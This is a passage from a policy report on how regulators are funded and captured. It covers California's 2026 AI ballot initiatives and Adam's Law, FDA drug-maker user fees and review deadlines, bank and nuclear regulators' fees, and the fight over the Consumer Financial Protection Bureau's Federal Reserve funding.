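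OpenAI had shelved the measure without formally ending it. In March a coalition was still asking the company to withdraw it fully (EPIC, 2026). The deadline for filing signatures was August 10, and OpenAI had pledged 10 million dollars to a political committee for the measure, more than it usually costs to qualify a statute for the ballot. Legislators negotiating a chatbot bill that spring therefore had some reason to think the company could revive its own version, although there is no evidence that it threatened to.

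### What the legislature passed instead

Steyer had told Axios that quick legislation would be better than a campaign because it would save a lot of money. In late August 2026 the legislature passed Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 10, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

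The law keeps the joint measure's age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits, and it restores families' right to sue when a company breaks the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default protections or harmful outputs. Legislators narrowed that right in amendments three days before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach the governor the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and no evidence connects the attempt to the amendments.

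The ballot initiatives may have helped produce the 2026 chatbot law, but they were not the only pressure for it. Newsom vetoed one chatbot bill in 2025 and signed a broadly similar one in 2026, after two ballot campaigns had raised the prospect of voters deciding instead. OpenAI lobbied against the first bill but supported the second, which it described as building on its ballot measure. However, the legislature had passed the 2025 bill before anyone filed an initiative, so most legislators did not need that threat to act. By March 2026, at least seven families had also sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, which gave both the company and the governor other reasons to accept a law.

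Whatever led to Adam's Law, it lacks the protection that voter approval could have given it, so a later legislature can weaken it as easily as the wiretapping statute.

### Measures that would have limited development

Steyer's and OpenAI's proposals covered products for children. The three others would have restrained the development of AI itself, and none had wealthy backers.

Alexander Oldham, who had worked in his family's boat charter business, filed two ballot initiatives on December 1, 2025. One would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. Companies with advanced systems would have had to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities. The commission could have limited the expansion if the plan was inadequate. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* also lists powers to license, audit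 and fine companies. The second initiative would have required AI companies that promise to serve humanity to file plans for keeping that promise, and it would have created another commission to approve the plans.

Oldham withdrew both ballot measures in late February 2026. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told Politico he did so "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign watchdog, to investigate his connections. His stepsister is a senior employee of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and his mother had invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case to OpenAI. Oldham said he and his stepsister weren't close, and that he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed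 them.

The complaint is documented, but describing it as intimidation is Oldham's interpretation. Voters have an interest in knowing whether one AI company is secretly sponsoring a measure against another, and it is legal to ask a regulator to investigate. But such a request burdens a person without lawyers far more than a company. The complaint probably didn't change the outcome, because Oldham also said he never intended a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness.

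The fifth measure came from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and Poornima Ramarao, whose late son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI. It would have applied to nonprofit research organizations that had become for-profit companies or transferred assets to them, as OpenAI had. A new state board would have had to approve any material expansion of their AI capabilities. California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) estimates the yearly cost at millions to tens of millions of dollars, and possibly more than $100 million. Fees and penalties on the regulated organizations would generally have covered this, so the board would have depended less on the legislature for money than most regulators do.

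Ramarao had until August 3, 2026 to file her signatures. On its website, the campaign asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people to pay for the effort. Musk and Zuckerberg both run competitors of OpenAI, so taking their money would have exposed the campaign to the bootleggers-and-Baptists objection. It is unclear how far the signature drive got.

### Why local votes went the other way

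Industry did much worse on November 3, 2026, in local votes on data centers, which house the computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

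The comparison with California is loose, since none of the four abandoned measures lost a vote. They ran into difficulty earlier, while gathering signatures, which costs much less in a town. If a local petition needed 1,000 signatures, volunteers could collect them in a few weekends, while collecting the 546,651 needed in California takes a paid operation and usually a rich sponsor. Companies also had to fight local measures in dozens of places at once, and could not end them all by settling with one proponent.

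The data center question was also simpler. Opponents talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which people can judge from where they live. California's voters would have faced thirteen pages of definitions on a subject that divided them. In a 2025 poll that Klaus and colleagues cite, 46 percent of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. Voters who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no, which normally helps the industry. But residents who are unsure about a data center may prefer to keep the field as it is, which helps the opponents.

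These results overstate national opposition, because measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. The measures also restrain AI only indirectly. A company that loses in one town can build in the next county, and zoning rules don't affect which models the company trains or releases.

### Proposition 22

Companies can also use ballot initiatives to avoid regulation. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart faced a new California law that would have made them treat their drivers as employees with full benefits. They spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which effectively exempted them, according to CalMatters. Opponents, mostly labor unions, spent roughly a tenth as much. About 59 percent of voters approved the measure on the same day that Proposition 24 passed.

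Proposition 22 requires any amendment to be consistent with the measure's purpose and to win seven-eighths of the votes in each house. That is 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators, so 11 Assembly members or six senators can block a change. Adam's Law would have fallen six votes short of this threshold in the Assembly, where 64 members voted for it and four voted against.

The drivers' side then challenged Proposition 22 in court, but the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The measure has survived an organized attack, as a good restraint should, but the industry wrote it, and its protection against amendment makes it hard for the public's elected representatives to change. OpenAI's two-thirds requirement was milder but would have had the same kind of effect.

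### What campaign money can buy

The companies' $200 million may have decided the vote on Proposition 22, or the measure may have been popular anyway. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) examined this question across many measures, using a survey of interest groups and campaign contribution records from several states. It found that business groups could often block initiatives they disliked but had much more trouble passing new laws of their own. On that evidence, industry money is mainly a danger to restraints that others propose.

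De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser challenged half of this conclusion in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011). Sponsors spend most when they expect a close race or a defeat, so simply comparing spending with results makes their money look useless. A campaign that spends $50 million and loses by two points might have lost by ten without the money. The study isolated the effect of spending with instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in spending unrelated to a measure's popularity. It covered California propositions from 1976 to 2004 and checked the result against early polls for some of the measures. Money spent in favor substantially raised a measure's chance of passing, and money spent against lowered it by a comparable amount.

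The later study deals with a flaw in the simple comparisons, so its finding deserves more weight, but it depends on the instruments being related to the vote only through campaign spending. Its data also end in 2004, long before any campaign on the scale of Proposition 22. If the finding still holds, AI companies can use spending to win some protection at the ballot as well as to defeat restraints, and supporters of a restraint need money of their own.

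### Where initiatives are possible

Only 21 states let citizens propose statutes, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. In nine of them, some or all proposals go to the legislature first, which gives companies an extra chance to lobby.

State officials can also make the process harder, as Montana's have by tightening the rules on collecting signatures and setting the highest filing fee in the country (Sabino, 2026, *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach*). In November 2026 voters mostly resisted such changes. They rejected proposals in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah to require 60 percent for some constitutional amendments, and one in Idaho to forbid initiatives on drug policy. A similar 60 percent proposal in California was behind as of November 5, with no final result yet (Sabino, 2026, *Voters Are Siding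 with Direct Democracy in Seven States*). Missouri and Montana voters went further and made the initiative a fundamental right in their constitutions, by margins of 20 and 30 points, so courts there must now examine new obstacles to initiatives much more strictly.

The United States has no national ballot initiative process, and federal law could still preempt any state measure that passes.

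## Drug makers' fees and the US Food and Drug Administration

Proposition 24 gave California's privacy agency a guaranteed sum from general taxes. The usual alternative is to charge the regulated companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, has collected fees from drug makers since 1993, and the fees now cover more than three-quarters of the cost of its drug review program. The studies give more reason to worry about the deadlines that came with the fees than about the money itself, which critics say makes the FDA too friendly to industry.

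### How the fees work

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 to speed up drug approvals (Congressional Research Service, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, 2002). The FDA would use drug makers' fees to hire reviewers, and in exchange it promised to decide on applications by set deadlines. The original limit was 12 months (Harvard News Office, 2008). In 1997 Congress shortened it to 10 months for standard applications and kept a six-month limit for priority ones (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). A refusal also counts as a decision, so the deadlines don't require the FDA to approve a drug.

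Companies pay a fee when they apply for approval, and another every year for each prescription drug they have on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) lists the fiscal 2024 fees as $4,048,695 for an application with clinical data and $416,734 for each marketed drug. A company with ten drugs and one new application would have owed about $8.2 million. Small companies filing their first application can get a waiver, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee.

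The law sets the total that FDA should collect, using a formula that adjusts a base amount for inflation, workload and hiring. FDA then divides that total among the companies, with 80 percent coming from annual fees. In fiscal 2025, the annual fees were supposed to raise $1.18 billion. If that amount had been split evenly among 2,900 drugs, the fee for each would have been about $408,000. Approving one more drug would have lowered each fee by about $140 without bringing FDA any more money.

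Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, not replace it. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists three conditions for collecting and spending the fees. FDA's general appropriation must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The agency must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did that year, also adjusted for inflation. Congress must also specify the fee total in the yearly appropriations act.

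The law required FDA to spend at least 288 million dollars of appropriated money on drug review in 2025, and it spent 399 million. But that minimum rises only with inflation, and drug makers' fees have grown much faster. The fees paid for 7 percent of the program in fiscal 1993 and 77 percent (1.36 billion of 1.76 billion dollars) in fiscal 2025. They covered 66 percent of FDA's whole budget for human drugs in 2022, according to the *FDA User Fee Issue Brief* (2023) from ASPE, the health department's policy office.

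The fees don't free FDA from the yearly budget vote, because Congress still has to specify the total. They don't protect its staff either. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA positions, more than one in six, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review. FDA's unspent fee money grew from $297 million to $414 million that fiscal year. Its main drug center had filled only one of four reviewer positions created to handle a growing workload.

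### Faster reviews

Reviews did become much faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees. Medians are also not directly comparable with averages, which a few very slow reviews can raise, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain.

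The fee law brought more staff and new deadlines at the same time, so comparing approval times before and after the law can't separate their effects. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and three colleagues found that approval times fell as the FDA's staff grew, and that it made little difference whether fees or appropriations paid the salaries. If that is right, Congress could have sped up approvals about as much by funding the staff with tax money.

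### Deadlines and drug safety

The best-known study of the deadlines is *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008). It covered all new molecular entities, meaning drugs with a previously unapproved active ingredient, that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals began to cluster in the two months before each deadline.

Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the strongest that the FDA puts on a label. The first estimate is very imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

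Drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems than those approved soon after it, possibly because reviewers rushed to finish. Another possible explanation is that doubtful drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided when the deadline approaches. But the drugs approved soon after the deadline had taken even longer, which makes this explanation less likely.

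Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that FDA was preparing a rebuttal of the study, and three agency employees published one in the same medical journal a few months later. They disputed the study's data and said FDA's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and replied that the main pattern remained.

A different team, Downing and colleagues (2017), found a similar pattern in newer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. The effect is smaller than the one found in 2008, but the estimate is more precise and doesn't depend on the disputed data.

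The effect may have little to do with who pays. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges also had more serious side effects. Regulators had not promised industry decisions by those dates, so they seem to hurry to finish reviews before any date that matters to them.

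Researchers disagree more about whether the fee law as a whole made drugs less safe. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) linked faster reviews to an increase in serious adverse reactions, while a study by Grabowski and Wang the same year found no significant link. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) examined 748 drugs and found 21.2 new black-box warnings and safety withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before the fee law, and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Better monitoring or changes in the kinds of drugs companies developed could also explain that difference.

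The law may have done more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the benefit is large enough that cutting the extra reviewers would be a poor response to the deadline problem. According to *Psychiatric Times*, Carpenter and colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines.

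### The renewal due in 2027

FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA negotiates with drug makers over what it will do in return for the money and records its promises in a commitment letter to Congress. The current authority expires on September 30, 2027.

The talks on its replacement took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. FDA met separately with patient and consumer groups only seven times. The last of these meetings lasted half an hour and mainly confirmed that the negotiations were over, according to FDA's minutes (2026). The groups asked whether FDA would publish its recommended changes to the statute as well as the letter. FDA said this would differ from past practice but agreed to consider it. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, had already objected that only industry could attend the negotiating meetings.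 It wants Congress to bring the fees as close to zero as possible.

Industry won some of what it asked for. FDA had proposed a 10 million dollar penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April 2026 this had become a fee cut of about 2 million dollars for companies that ran them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The August draft halves the application fee if the application includes data from at least one early US trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) also describes a change that could ease deadline pressure by allowing FDA one three-month extension if a factory inspection finds problems.

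Drug makers did not win one of their requests, a 1.5 percent cap on the yearly inflation adjustment. The cap would have cut FDA's fee revenue by about $36 million in fiscal 2025. FDA's leaders refused to discuss it, according to minutes of a November meeting (FDA, 2025).

The same minutes show industry defending public funding. FDA can use the fees only if it spends a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review, though the law allows a shortfall of 3 to 5 percent. FDA wanted to raise the allowed shortfall to 15 percent, or about 43 million dollars at the 2025 minimum. Drug makers objected that Congress could then cut its own contribution. In December they added that the change might leave them paying an even larger share, according to FDA (2025).

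The minimum can also harm FDA work that fees don't support. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported in 2025 that under a House budget bill, the agency might have to cut such work to meet the minimum for drug review.

In *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026), Hobbs, a journalist who covers the agency, describes the new agreement as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it and to involve less hiring. Public comments closed in October, and the FDA must send the package to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official doesn't expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal.

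### Paying, negotiating and expiring

People who worry about "industry funding" of the FDA usually have three things in mind: drug makers pay the fees, they negotiate the terms, and the law authorizing the fees expires. Congress could have adopted any one of these without the others.

Payment alone probably gives industry the least influence. The law fixes the total in advance, and FDA keeps an application fee even if it refuses the drug. Tobacco companies pay for nearly all the work of FDA's tobacco center, but the statute sets the amount at $712 million a year, with no expiry date and no negotiation over review deadlines. The center has refused applications for about a million flavored e-cigarette products. FDA might have been just as strict with public money, since tobacco has no medical benefit to weigh against its harm, but the case shows that a regulator can refuse the companies that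 pay for it.

Negotiating the fee terms gives drug makers a direct say in how FDA works. The review deadlines are part of what they get for their fees, and are also the feature with the best evidence of harm. Congress could correct a bad bargain, but in each past renewal it generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

An expiring fee program gives power to anyone who can delay its renewal. In 2022 FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, warned employees that the agency's fee money would last only about five weeks past the deadline, RAPS reported. Without some assurance from Congress, FDA would have had to start notifying staff whose jobs depended on the fees. With four days left, Democrats accepted a bill without major additions (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms*). They had wanted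 reforms of diagnostic tests, dietary supplements and cosmetics.

Expiry has also worked against drug makers. Congress used the 2007 renewal, three years after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn, to give FDA new powers to require safety studies and label changes. A lapse would hurt companies too, because FDA would take longer to review their applications. Expiry helps industry mainly because FDA has to negotiate again every five years. Congress could end that by making the fees permanent, as it has done with many other FDA fees, but it would lose a regular chance to improve the law.

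By Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, this is not a clear case of capture. Drug makers acted deliberately, and drug reviews became faster, as they wanted, but many patients wanted that too. AIDS activists protested outside FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster approvals, and faster reviews probably saved lives. The stronger complaint is that patients and consumer groups take no part in the negotiations that set the terms.

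### Banks that could choose their regulator

Fees are more dangerous when the companies that pay them can switch regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision regulated savings and loan associations, or thrifts, and depended on the fees it charged them. A thrift could convert to another type of bank and pay its fees to a different regulator, and a bank could also convert to a thrift. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, switched from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

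The office also depended heavily on Washington Mutual, which supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. Examiners identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years, but their superiors took little formal action until 2008, when the bank collapsed in the largest bank failure in US history. The head of the office had called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent" in an email. Congress abolished the office in 2010 and gave most of its work to other banking regulators.

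The fees were not the only possible cause. Thrifts had to keep most of their assets in housing and consumer loans, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator. The Comptroller's office was also funded by fees from banks that could switch regulators, and Congress kept it.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), a study of state banks, gives a cleaner comparison because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. State regulators generally depend on fees from banks that could switch to a national charter, but the researchers attributed the leniency mostly to concern for the local economy and differences in resources, and found no support for self-interest as an explanation. The case against letting companies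 choose their regulator therefore rests more on the incentive and the record of one failed agency than on a measured effect.

That incentive would be strong in AI. If five frontier developers split a regulator's costs equally, each would supply 20 percent of the regulator's revenue, a larger share than Washington Mutual did. New York plans to charge large AI developers for oversight and will have only a few payers, but they can't choose another regulator for its law. Companies can replace auditors they hire themselves more easily than they can change regulators.

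### Reactor owners who cannot leave

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay about $5 million a year per power reactor, plus hourly charges for application reviews. The owner of a commercial power reactor has no other federal regulator to turn to, so it can't threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

The commission has still been lenient at times, even though its own income is safe. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but let the plant run for several more weeks. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced the delay.

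Industry can also ask Congress to change the fees. After several reactors closed, the remaining owners worried about paying a growing share, and a 2019 law capped the yearly fee. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 then cut the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs by more than half. It also required the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Congress made both changes in public and had its own reasons to want more reactors.

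In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to enforce that deadline with a cap on the hourly fees it collects. If a review runs long, the commission must finish it without billing for the extra hours. This ties money to speed more directly than the drug fee law does, since FDA doesn't have to refund an application fee when its review is late. If the findings of the drug studies hold for reactors, the riskiest approvals will be those issued just before the deadline, but there is no comparable evidence on reactors yet.

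The president also dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a specific reason. The fact that licensees can't leave doesn't protect the commission against that, because their fees pay its costs but don't determine who runs it. The same year, the Department of Energy began a program to authorize some test reactors itself, outside the commission's licensing process. The program gives some developers an alternative while they are still testing their designs, though it doesn't cover commercial power plants.

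## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: money that Congress does not vote each year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US consumer law on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other financial products. Congress created it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than from a yearly budget vote or fees on the companies it regulates. The Federal Reserve earns interest on the securities it holds and charges banks for services.

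Until 2025, funding the bureau without a yearly vote in Congress kept opponents there from cutting its budget. The arrangement has worked much less well since then, because the bureau's own leaders have tried to close the bureau.

### How the funding works

Each quarter the director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap. From fiscal 2013, the cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted each year for growth in the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. Those expenses were about $4.98 billion, so the cap for fiscal 2013 was about $598 million. By fiscal 2025 it had risen to $823 million. The bureau keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and a director who needs more than the cap allows can ask Congress for it.

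The senators who drafted the law believed that dependence on yearly appropriations had exposed an earlier regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to repeated pressure from Congress. That office supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The senators concluded that funding outside the yearly process was "absolutely essential" to a regulator's independence. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, later quoted that phrase in a brief for current and former members of Congress.

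The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's experience shows how the consumer bureau might have fared if Congress had set its budget. Dodd-Frank also gave the commission a large new market to oversee, but left it dependent on appropriations. For fiscal 2012 the president requested $308 million for the commission and Congress provided $205 million. The consumer bureau could draw up to $548 million that year without asking Congress. The comparison is rough because the two agencies did different work, but they faced the same Congress in the same year.

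### The first decade

By its own count, the bureau had obtained about $14 billion in relief for consumers by its tenth anniversary in July 2021, and more than $21 billion by early 2025. These totals include reduced loan balances and canceled debts as well as refunds. In the bureau's first enforcement case, in 2012, Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to two million customers whom its call centers had misled about credit card add-ons. In 2016 the bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million because employees had opened accounts customers hadn't asked for, and two other authorities penalized the bank at the same time. Consumers would have received some of this relief without the bureau, since other regulators and state attorneys general can also pursue lenders.

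Opponents tried several times to make the bureau's funding subject to a yearly vote in Congress. The House passed a bill to do this in 2017, but the Senate did not. Opponents had more success against individual rules. That same year, Congress repealed a rule that would have let customers join class actions against banks. It used a procedure that requires only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature.

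In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, the bureau's acting director, requested no money for the coming quarter and ran the bureau on its $177 million in reserves. He had tried to abolish the bureau when he was in Congress. Christopher Peterson, a law professor who had worked there, counted about 80 percent fewer public enforcement cases in 2018 than in 2015. Mulvaney could have had more money by asking for it, so a shortage of money did not cause the drop.

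### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Trade associations for payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans, sued to overturn a 2017 rule on their business. They argued that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional, which made the rule invalid. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury except through "Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed with the lenders in 2022, which put all the bureau's rules in doubt.

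The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it, and that Dodd-Frank does both. The lenders had objected that the director chooses the amount and that the permission never expires. Thomas answered with examples from the 1790s, when Congress often let officials spend up to a maximum sum and allowed the customs service and the Post Office to fund themselves from the money they collected. The Constitution sets a time limit only on appropriations for armies, which can last no more than two years, and this suggests that others can last longer.

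Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought this reduced the clause to a formality. He thought the clause was meant to make the executive branch depend on the legislature for money, as Parliament had made the English king depend on it. He accepted that older agencies had been funded by fees or had permanent funding, but argued that none had combined all of the bureau's powers to set its own budget under a high cap, draw the money from another agency that didn't need appropriations either, and keep the surplus indefinitely.

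Alito was right that the combination was unusual. But Congress still controlled the money, because it could lower the cap by passing an ordinary law, and it did so 14 months later.

The lenders lost the case but still escaped most of the rule. In 2020, under a director chosen by President Trump, the bureau had already repealed the part that required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay. In March 2025, days before the rest took effect, the bureau said that enforcing it would not be a priority.

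### Zero dollars

President Trump dismissed the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025. Within a week he named Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as acting head. Vought's first request to the Federal Reserve was for $0, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Payments Dive quoted him as saying that the bureau's balance of $711.6 million was already excessive and that he was turning off a "spigot" that had contributed to its "unaccountability".

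The union representing the bureau's employees sued, alleging that Vought had told staff to stop all work, canceled contracts, fired 70 people and closed the headquarters. On March 28, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington issued a preliminary injunction that barred mass dismissals while the case continued.

Congress then lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a budget law signed on July 4. House Republicans had proposed 5 percent, and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee wanted zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a complete cutoff didn't qualify for the procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. At fiscal 2025 levels, the change lowered the cap from $823 million to about $446 million.

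The funding design protected the bureau from yearly cuts, but Congress could still cut its funding by passing a single law. Under Proposition 24, by contrast, California's legislature would need voters' approval to cut the privacy agency's guaranteed budget.

### A dispute over two words

Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". Both agencies had always taken this to mean the Federal Reserve's total revenue. Days after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, argued that the phrase meant profit, and several companies that the bureau had sued used his argument in their defense. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion in an opinion that Vought had requested.

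The distinction mattered because the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss. After it raised interest rates in 2022, it paid banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on its securities. If it earns $100 billion in a year and pays $110 billion in interest, it has $100 billion from which to pay the bureau under the old reading and nothing under the new one. The bureau's funding would then depend on interest rates, regardless of how lenders treated their customers.

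A month before the opinion, Vought had said in an interview he was working to "close down the agency". He now told the courts that the bureau had spent its reserves and could not lawfully ask the Federal Reserve for more. He asked Congress for the money instead, which would have made the bureau depend on the kind of budget vote Dodd-Frank was meant to avoid.

Three trial judges rejected the new reading. On December 30, 2025, Jackson called it an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to get around her injunction (KSL's *Trump administration must fund US consumer finance watchdog, judge says*). Vought then requested $145 million to keep the bureau running through March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026).

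In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California ruled for three nonprofits that use the bureau's services. The government had argued that the case was moot, partly because the Federal Reserve was profitable again. It cited a drop in the Federal Reserve's accumulated shortfall from $243.818 billion to $243.700 billion, or about 0.05 percent.

The most detailed ruling on the director's duty came from Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon on September 25, 2026, in a case brought by more than 20 states. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*, she held that the director must request funds, and that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns before expenses.

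These rulings restored the bureau's money, but the director still decides how much to request. Davila's order requires the amount that the director "determines to be reasonably necessary", according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). Jackson's injunction is stricter because it requires enough money for the bureau to meet its legal obligations, but it is temporary.

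### The bureau in late 2026

The fight over staff has lasted even longer. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of employees. In August 2025 two of three appeals judges sided with Vought, but the full appeals court took up the case and the injunction stayed in place. In March 2026 the bureau proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556 (ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB pauses planned workforce reduction* (2026)).

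The full court refused in June to let that plan go ahead immediately and sent it to Jackson for review. It did not decide how far a president may shrink an agency without Congress (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026)). In July the two sides asked for a pause until 60 days after the Senate confirmed a new director, Brian Johnson, or until January 3, 2027 if it did not confirm him (*Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026)). Jackson agreed.

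Johnson was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. At his hearing he declined to endorse abolishing the bureau, calling it "a creature of statute" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB*). He also promised senators "an open mind about staffing levels", Banking Dive reported. The Senate Banking Committee approved him on a party-line vote in September. The full Senate had still not confirmed him by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to do so (2026, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*). Vought's term had ended on August 1, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over as acting director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

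The bureau still exists and has money, but it does little of its former work. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) described it as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing its earlier actions. In February 2025, for example, it dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest.

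Whether this is regulatory capture depends on what industry did, which is one part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The courts found a clear gap between the statute and the way the bureau's leaders applied it, which is the sign of capture that Carpenter proposed. Companies had also supplied lawsuits and arguments. But Vought had his own reasons for wanting the bureau gone, and there is little evidence that industry caused his decisions. In its letter, the Chamber calls for "foundational structural reform" and supports a nominee who says he will carry out the law, a more moderate position than Vought's.

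The distinction matters less to someone designing a regulator, because a director who wants to close an agency can do the same damage whether a company persuaded him or he reached that view alone.

### Who can dismiss the head of a regulator

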